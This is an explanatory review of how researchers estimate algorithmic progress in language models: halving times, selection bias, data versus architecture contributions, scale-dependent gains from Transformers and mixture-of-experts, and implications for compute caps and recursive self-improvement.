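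For language models, the best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose lead author is Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The team worked in four steps:

1. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 with a published error on one of three standard test texts, a known number of parameters (N) and a known number of training tokens (D). They kept at most three models per paper, so that near-identical models would not count as independent evidence.
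2. They took Chinchilla's formula for the loss and replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date. In this formula, a 2022 model behaves like a 2018 model with more parameters and more data.
3. They fitted about 90 versions of the formula and judged each one by how well it predicted models they had left out of the fit.
4. They converted the fitted growth rates into halving times. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up. If better methods halve the parameters needed every 24 months and the data needed every 12 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

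The paper estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, which means it fell by a factor of nearly 3 per year. The uncertainty interval for the halving time ran from about 2 to 22 months. The team's preferred formula gave 8.4 months in the paper's first version and 6.1 months in the published one.

The paper's most quoted figure, that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, is an extrapolation from the halving time. Nine years contain 14.4 periods of 7.5 months (the median across all versions of the formula), and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The slow end of the interval, 22.5 months, gives a factor of only 28. The fast end, 1.7 months, gives more than 10¹⁹, and the team is sceptical of rates that high. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

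Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The team also divided the fall in prediction error among its causes using Shapley values, a game theory method that adds the causes in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. By this method, larger models and more data accounted for about three quarters of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and more efficient use of data accounted for one quarter.

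If two causes are useless without each other, a Shapley split still produces percentages, giving each cause half the credit. The team's formula doesn't include such cases because it treats every improvement as a saving in compute. The team estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but noted that this could be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute.

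They also admit that algorithms improved as compute grew in their data, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and that they cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

### Whitfill's objection

Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

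This can bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, some of the gains from their methods will be counted as gains from data, and algorithmic progress will look too slow. But a laboratory with excellent methods may lead its rivals with a modest amount of data. Good models will then be paired with small datasets, so the formula will understate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

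Whitfill simulated this with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting the true rate of progress at 45% per year. The formula gave 16.5% per year when hidden algorithm quality had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

To judge whether the estimate is too high or too low, Whitfill compared how much data helps in the fitted formula and in controlled experiments. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, and about 0.04 in the formula. Ten times as much data cuts the data part of the loss by 57% with an exponent of 0.37, but by only 9% with 0.04. As a first guess, Whitfill suggests that the formula overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. The compute needed would then halve every six years instead of every eight months,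 and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

That correction is probably too large. Whitfill says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One possible reason is that the experiments include a fixed minimum for the loss, while the team's formulas mostly leave it out. Fitting the same flattening results without a minimum requires a smaller exponent, and the formula for GPT-3's loss, which also has no minimum, has an exponent of 0.048 on compute. The team reports that including the minimum did not change its halving times in practice. Still, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter, and it applies to nearly every estimate that relies on published results.

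### Later estimates

More recent estimates mostly measure benchmark scores instead of loss. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

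A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 1, it scores 73%. Because many models have been tested on several of the benchmarks, researchers can use the fit to compare two models that were never tested on the same one. They can then estimate how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same capability.

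Epoch AI has collected the results, along with estimates by Aaron Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. All of them mostly reflect pretraining.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Same data, simpler regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
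| Same data, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |

Direct comparisons can be badly wrong when they include few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, which performed about as well but had used around five times as much compute. If that were a trend, compute efficiency would improve fivefold every month, or 244 million-fold per year. A comparison over a longer period is more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times per year.

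Ho's own best guess is 10 times per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Unlike most of the estimates in the table, it is meant to include training after pretraining, though laboratories publish very little about how much compute that uses. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10 times per year it would be about a million times more efficient. To Ho, the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. He suggests that some changes save more compute at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, and that much of the improvement came from better data.

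### Testing models and data separately

An experiment from September 2026 tested the second explanation directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb's makers used a trained classifier to select useful pages from a far larger web crawl.

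The researchers trained combinations of these at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and looked for the best split between parameters and tokens at each. Every run used the same tokenizer, text length and batch size. They could not compare losses fairly across different training texts, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
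|---|---|---|
| Model recipe alone | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Text collection alone | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 | 15 |

On a logarithmic scale, the factor of 12.0 from data counts for 2.48 and the factor of 3.7 for 1.31, so data supplied about two thirds of the total.

The last two rows of the table show that the two gains are not independent. If they were, changing both would have cut the compute needed 44-fold, but the measured reduction is only about 15-fold, and the researchers' error bars run from 11 to 20. Once a developer has the 2025 text, switching to the 2025 recipe reduces compute only by a further factor of 1.25 (15/12.0). Data's share of the joint gain is 92% if the developer changes the data first and 52% if the recipe comes first. The average, which is the Shapley value, is 72%. Data contributes more in either order, but "two thirds"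 is only one of several defensible estimates of its share.

The researchers conclude that the gains are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and found that adding one number for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Gains in score can add up like this even when the compute savings overlap and so don't multiply. Suppose a new recipe adds 2 points to the score whatever the text. If ten times as much compute adds 4 points with the old text, the recipe is worth a factor of 3.2 in compute. If ten times as much compute adds 8 points with the new text, the same 2 points are worth a factor of only 1.8. Some of the remaining 12% of the variation could also come from interaction between recipe and text, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

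### How far the result extends

The largest training run in this experiment used about a thirty-thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. The tests also favour certain kinds of text, and a programming test would have favoured different data. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with simple multiple-choice questions in English.

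The model recipes may save more compute than the figures suggest. The researchers tuned mainly the learning rate, using small searches and a fitted rule, and they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars. They also left out better tokenizers and savings that appear only with long texts or when a finished model is used. Their estimates for the GPT-NeoX recipe and the Pile dataset are extrapolations.

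They warn against concluding that model design was unimportant. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing the instabilities and memory shortages that stop large runs. Runs of 10¹⁹ FLOPs rarely have these problems, so the experiment could not measure how much solving them helps. There was one hint of these problems, when their version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on the Pile.

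Large training runs also need large datasets, just as they need stable optimisers, but small runs don't reveal this. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs calls for about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than one pass through OpenWebText. Every dataset was therefore large enough, and the experiment mainly compared the quality of the text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would have required about 1,700 passes through OpenWebText.

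### Is better data algorithmic progress?

Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress", a label they often apply to every gain that compute can't explain. Epoch AI considers his the best argument for the importance of data. Developers used to train on almost raw web pages, but they now use heavily processed and often synthetic text that targets the tasks they want their models to do. They also spend a great deal on this data. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Model designs have changed much less. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, have nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better.

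DistilBERT, a small model trained on the output of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But that 3% leaves out BERT's own training, which DistilBERT depended on. Analysts who count only the small model's training therefore overstate how much compute was saved.

Better data accounts for more of some estimates than others. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes notes that the 2024 estimate was based on prediction error on fixed texts, which better training data reduces only slightly. Training on text that resembles exam questions can raise a model's benchmark score without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia. This may partly explain why several benchmark-based estimates are higher. The 2024 team found that most of the efficiency gain came from needing less data, but Ho considers this weak evidence because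 small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the finding.

Readers who replied to Byrnes objected to the distinction between better algorithms and better data. One pointed out that better synthetic data comes from better algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely from games it played against itself, which would not usually be counted as progress in data collection. Another noted that an automatic filter produced FineWeb-Edu, a popular set of educational web pages, because there were too many pages to pick by hand.

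They are right about filters and self-play, which are methods a laboratory can invent and reuse. Expert-written answers are different, because a laboratory has to keep paying for more of them, as it does for chips. Whether a good filter counts as data or as an algorithm matters little to the question of whether progress comes from scale alone, because either way it gets better results from the same compute.

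### Does filtering still help large models?

The gain from filtering may shrink as training runs grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text for as long as that helped.

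With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking any filtered version except possibly the most strictly filtered one. Filtering probably helps a short run by limiting it to the most useful text. A long run on a small collection uses up that text, and the model then probably learns less from further repetition than it would from new text of lower quality. Large models could even learn from web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

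Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a collection of 240 trillion, 24,000 times the size of the largest sample. They estimate that training on the whole collection would beat training on text selected by one standard filter, RefinedWeb, once compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOPs, more than 300,000 times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. This is no reason to stop filtering now, but it suggests that part of the 12-fold gain from data depends on using small models with plenty of text to choose from, and that a larger run would gain less from the same filter.

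### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

A comparison in dollars also includes gains from better hardware. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, his small open-source training project, could match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips for three hours. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years.

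Byrnes suggests how this might divide up:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |

The hardware figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% per year. The other three are Byrnes's guesses, chosen so that the product is 600, and he says he did not check them in detail. His figures for algorithms and data agree fairly well with the 2026 experiment. His factor of 5 over seven years for algorithms is 1.26 per year, compared with 1.24 for the model recipes in the experiment. His factor for data is 1.35 per year, compared with 1.51.

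Dario Amodei based his 2025 estimate on a figure his team published in 2020, a factor of about 1.68 per year, which excludes hardware and the efficiency of running models. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data give almost the same rate, multiplying to 40 over seven years, or 1.69 per year. Including better use of the hardware raises Byrnes's total to 100, or 1.93 per year. Amodei raised his own estimate to 4 per year because he thought that progress had sped up since 2020 and that the efficiency of running models should count too.

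Besides the double counting that Byrnes suspects, model size may explain part of the gap between 1.93 and 4. Amodei had the largest models in mind, whereas nanochat only has to match a model from 2019. A method that saves compute only in very large runs would therefore not lower nanochat's cost.

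## Do better algorithms help more at larger scale?

A method saves more compute in large runs than in small ones if its loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the old method's loss is A × C^(−a) and the new one's is B × C^(−b). C is training compute, and "loss" here means only the part above a fixed minimum that no method can remove. To match the old method at compute C, the new one needs some other amount, C′:

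B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = C/C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain grows with compute. With a = 0.075 and b = 0.1, the exponent is 0.25, so 10,000 times more compute makes the gain ten times larger. A method with a gain of 5 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs would have a gain of 50 at 10²², with no further change to the algorithm. At about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the old and new methods would perform equally well, and a laboratory that tested the new one with less compute would find it worse.

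C in this formula is the old method's compute. Developers usually know the new method's compute, C′, because that is what they run. In terms of C′, the gain grows as C′^(b/a − 1). In the example, the new method's compute rises only 1,000-fold, from 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while the gain rises tenfold.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such differences in slope because the savings they found at small scale were far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 analysis estimated. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, reverted one modern feature at a time, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

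| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing the input to each block instead of the running state | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encodings, which mark word order by rotating queries and keys | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer nonlinear function inside each block | 1.17 |
| A simpler normalization that skips subtracting the mean | 1.09 |
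| Newer learning rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

Even these modest gains combine to less than their product. When the researchers reverted four features at once to build a "retro" Transformer, multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55 for the modern version, but the measured gain was only 1.33. The leading design for language before the Transformer was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads tokens one at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7 over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9.

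Their explanation is that a part from an old design works worse in a modern one than among the parts it was designed for, like a Model T engine in a modern car. Removing features one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. But the size of the shortfall depends on the method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7 and 5.9. With the latter figures, the four features' combined gain is much closer to the product of their separate gains, but the comparison with the LSTM falls even further short.

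Including rough figures from other studies for mixture-of-experts models (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x) brings the total to about 76x. This leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers across a range of sizes, with the largest Transformer at 29 million parameters. All of them used the same web text and tokenizer, with a separate search for the learning rate of each design. They fitted the loss above an assumed minimum of 1.9 to a power law in compute:

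| Network | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have almost the same slope, which is why the researchers treat the features that separate them as scale-invariant. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. Putting its numbers and the retro Transformer's into the formula shows what this does to the gain:

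| Compute of the Transformer (FLOPs) | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | about 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | about 30 |
| 10¹⁹ | about 130 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | about 1,400 |

The last row is the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take for 2023. Their own figure there, without the rounding of the exponents, is 1,309. They divide it between the change of architecture and the switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's way of allocating compute, and then add the scale-invariant changes:

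| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes whose value grows with compute account for 88% of the gain. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at a factor of 6,930. The new total is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 per year from 2012 to 2023, and it falls short of the 22,000 figure by a factor of 6.5. The researchers say possible causes of the gap include data selection, tokenizers, small innovations they didn't test, and error in the exponents. The comparison slightly favors the new total, because the 22,000 figure covers only 2014 to 2023.

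The same results imply much slower algorithmic progress for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, compared with a 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years under Moore's law.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the starting point

Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method from the first example and then changes only its compute, which it multiplies by eight every year. Its compute-equivalent gain over the old method doubles each year, because 8^(1/3) is 2. An analyst who uses the old method as the baseline will report that algorithms are improving by 100% per year, while one who uses the laboratory's method from the year before will report no improvement.

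Gundlach and colleagues make the same point using mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. Algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary dense Transformers because they assume that experts double efficiency at every scale.

The advantage over the LSTM is growing in the sense that a laboratory still using LSTMs would need ever more compute to keep up. But this doesn't show that researchers are still finding better methods. A forecaster who extends the trend to a world where compute has stopped growing is assuming that new discoveries will sustain it, when the trend may never have depended on a steady supply of them.

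The Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises from about 6 to about 1,400 in the table above. This rise needed both a better algorithm and more compute, so it can't be credited to either alone.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

By the usual estimate, the largest of these Transformer runs used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The figure of 3,360 therefore comes from extrapolating the curves across almost five powers of ten, so small errors in slope become large errors in the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Most of the gain came from the two scale-dependent changes throughout this range, so that finding is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

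The choice of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs also matters. GPT-3 had already been trained with 24 times as much compute in 2020, and at that budget the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be almost three times as large on the fitted curves.

Published translation results give a rough check from outside the experiments. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the smaller of the original 2017 Transformers used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to match or beat a system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of at least 23-fold. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ and performed about as well as a group of models that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of about 52-fold. The fitted curves give gains of about 90-fold and 175-fold at those budgets. The translation gains are three to four times smaller, but they come from a different task and different competing systems, including a convolutional design.

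It's also unclear why the Transformer's curve is steeper. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* attributes this to the Transformer's ability to process all the tokens of a text at once. That shortens training by using more of the chip at a time, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it can't explain a steeper fall in loss per FLOP. It does mean that comparing FLOPs probably understates the Transformer's practical advantage. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match a Transformer trained on 1.3 × 10²², and because it has to read each text in order, spreading that work over thousands of chips would be much harder.

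Other studies disagree about whether architecture changes the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite work on speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. But a translation study they cite found that several architectures, including a mix of LSTM and Transformer, benefited similarly from more data.

The estimated gain from the second scale-dependent change, from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's, comes only from calculation. Gundlach and colleagues take Chinchilla's formula for the loss as correct and work out how much compute Kaplan's allocation would waste. Their equation gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² (the 2023 budget) and 18 times at 10²⁴. They use Kaplan's basic formula. With the version adjusted for larger batches, the gain at the 2023 budget is about 2.2 times, which would lower the total gain from 3,360 times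 to about 2,000. The 2024 analysis estimated a gain of only 4 times for a model the size of PaLM.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues count as scale-invariant, mixture of experts is the largest. They took its twofold gain from earlier studies instead of measuring it. Most of the studies they cite found that much or less. One found a threefold gain, but it didn't compare models at the best size for each compute budget.

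Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the advantage over a dense model keeps growing with compute. The two estimates are inconsistent, since the larger one is for the smaller compute budget. If the gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is a factor of 7 instead of 2, the total gain rises from 3,360 to about 11,800, and the share from scale-dependent changes rises from 88% to 97% on a logarithmic scale.

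*Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at a factor of 7 to 11. The 7 comes from a mixture-of-experts model that trained about seven times faster than a dense model doing the same number of operations per token. The 11 comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train, while Llama took 30.84 million on more powerful chips and performed about as well or worse. The two models also differ in data, numerical precision and attention design, so the factor of 11 measures the combined effect of everything DeepSeek did differently and is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts alone.

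The gain from mixture-of-experts could plausibly grow with scale, because a larger model has room for more experts, each with enough capacity to specialise, and choosing between them takes a smaller share of the computation. The gain may therefore be a constant factor in studies that fix the number of experts, but increase in studies that raise the number with compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that newer methods for increasing the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but these fall outside the period they studied.

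### How tuning can create or hide a difference in slope

A method whose settings get worse as the model grows will appear to scale worse than it really does. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened to a group of newer optimisers that includes Muon. Earlier studies had disagreed about Muon. One found it consistently about twice as efficient as AdamW for models of 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Another found it at most 1.4 times as efficient, falling to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, which suggested that Muon would be of little use in a large run.

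Qiu and colleagues suspected that the gains depend on how an optimiser's settings are scaled with model size. They worked out how muP's learning rate rule changes for each optimiser, reduced weight decay in proportion to width, and trained Llama-style models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Muon and two related optimisers, SOAP and Shampoo, then kept a gain of close to 1.4x over a well-tuned AdamW at every size. When the researchers scaled the settings incorrectly, the gains quickly disappeared as the models grew, so an optimiser can seem to lose its advantage at scale because its learning rate followed the wrong rule.

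Small errors can easily distort comparisons between algorithms because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore have a larger effect than the advantage being measured.

Imperfect tuning may have hurt the LSTM's results. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths and fitted a learning-rate rule for each architecture, which is more careful than many such comparisons. But each trial lasted only 5% of the recommended training length, and the best learning rate usually falls as runs get longer, so the rates may have been too high for the full runs. They also acknowledge that researchers took years to find good scaling rules for Transformers and that similar effort might improve the LSTM's. Tuning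 made a large difference for plain gradient descent, which people long thought hopeless for Transformers. Small batches and high momentum brought it to within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW, but the researchers found it nearly impossible to scale with batches above 128.

Tuning both methods carefully causes a different problem for measuring total algorithmic progress, because the old method benefits from knowledge that its original users lacked. Suppose that a new optimiser cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 when both it and the old one are well tuned, and that a team without rules for hyperparameters would have used 3 times as much compute as necessary at this size. A fair test of the optimisers would measure only the factor of 1.4. It would miss the larger gain from knowing which settings to use, because both models were tuned with that knowledge.

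This applies to muP, to fitted formulas for the learning rate, and to the rules Gundlach and colleagues fitted for their experiments. It also applies to changes that mainly keep training stable, such as newer normalization. The researchers acknowledge that their measure captures only part of the value of such changes.

### What could researchers still improve on fixed compute?

If most past algorithmic gains grew with compute, freezing compute should slow progress, though how much depends on what the freeze covers. Researchers could still adopt methods whose value doesn't depend on scale, and look for new methods that work well at the existing scale.

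*Rethinking LLM Advancement* tries to separate algorithmic advances whose benefits depend on compute from those whose benefits don't. It uses published results to classify the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent, and normalization, rotary encodings and FlashAttention as compute-independent. The researchers then tested most of these on small GPT-2-style models. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how soon each one reached the baseline model's final loss.

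| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encodings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper presents the gain of 3.48 as evidence that models can improve without more compute. The advances behind that gain are supposed to work equally well at every scale, but the gain almost halves when the model roughly doubles in size. The compute-dependent methods do improve with size, though neither saves compute at either size. Sparse attention's gain below 1 in the larger model is puzzling, because it reached a lower loss than the baseline there (3.418 versus 3.542). Two nearby sizes are also too few to establish how a gain changes over several powers of ten.

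Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, is less optimistic than the paper about progress with fixed compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain, nearly all of it from the Transformer and its derivatives. On this view, advances such as layer normalization would keep improving models on fixed hardware, but slowly. Rapid progress would require another advance as rare as the Transformer, and laboratories with little compute might not recognise it.

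Tom Davidson, who helped introduce the compute-equivalent gain, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer laboratories can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that today's small experiments may be large enough to reveal a compute-dependent gain. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small compared with a frontier run, but it uses far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago.

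### How much compute did past discoveries take?

The Transformer itself supports Davidson's view. Barnett (2025) estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that training all the models for the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, on a single machine with eight chips. That is about one part in 8,000 of the compute OpenAI later used for GPT-3. The Transformer's advantage was already visible at that small scale, though it grew much larger with more compute.

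Barnett estimated the compute used for experiments in the original papers behind 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. He measured both the total operations and the speed of the hardware, because an experiment can need few operations but very fast hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training state between chips, needed almost no operations to test but required hardware about 600 times as fast as the machine used for the Transformer. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers could test them without training a full model.

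About half of the innovations, including the Transformer, would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and the same was true under a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But that tally weights every innovation equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one innovation supplied 72% of the gain, so the half that remains possible could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

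The compute used in such experiments has also grown by a factor of 2.53 per year, with a likely range of 1.86 to 3.38, excluding innovations that needed only a negligible amount. If this continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than three times GPT-3's training compute. The trend may reflect laboratories' budgets more than the compute the discoveries required. Researchers with less money would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

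Barnett's totals are also incomplete, because they cover only the successful experiments published in the paper that introduced each idea. They leave out failed attempts, earlier work that the idea built on, later tests at larger scale, and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories. The later tests matter most for scale-dependent methods, since confirming their gains requires paying for a larger run.

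### What would a cap on training runs do?

Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate progress at a fixed scale. With the actual growth in compute, the compute-equivalent gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold, a doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it was only 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the smaller gain still comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, so progress after that was even slower.

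This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs, such as one for an international agreement that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOPs. That proposal also recommends restricting algorithmic research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁶ FLOPs could be trained within the limit in a little over four years. If efficiency doubled only every 13 months, it would take about seven. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on compute would remain effective for longer than its supporters expect, which weakens the case for also restricting research.

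Slowing algorithmic progress while compute keeps growing would be difficult because larger training runs make scale-dependent advances easier to notice. Forethought discusses a proposal, *AI 2040*, under which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOPs to 10³² by 2035 while governments held back algorithmic progress. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and a researcher would need little skill to notice the improvement.

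Forethought also gives a reason why progress on fixed compute might be faster than the historical estimate suggests. If each level of compute makes new methods worthwhile, then the methods that work at 10¹⁸ FLOPs are a poor guide to those that work at 10²⁷ or 10³². Freezing compute at a high level could therefore leave researchers with many untested ideas that were useless at smaller scales. This is possible, but the argument for it rests on an analogy with what large brains and large organisations can do that small ones can't, whereas the argument for slower progress rests on measured curves. More ideas would remain untested if the freeze came soon after researchers reached a new scale, because they would have had less time to explore it.

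A limit on the size of individual training runs would leave most research compute unaffected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A laboratory under such a limit could still run many more experiments at the permitted size. A freeze on total compute would constrain both experiments and final training runs.

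### Could AI research accelerate without more compute?

The debate about fixed compute has become more urgent because AI systems now do part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that algorithmic progress speeds up as algorithms improve even though the supply of human researchers and compute stays the same. In its simplest usable form, the condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

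- the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort
- the response of research effort to better AI
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms

The paper takes algorithmic efficiency and research inputs to each triple every year, which gives a return to research of 1. To measure how capability responds to better algorithms, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across published models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, acceleration requires each additional point on the index to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

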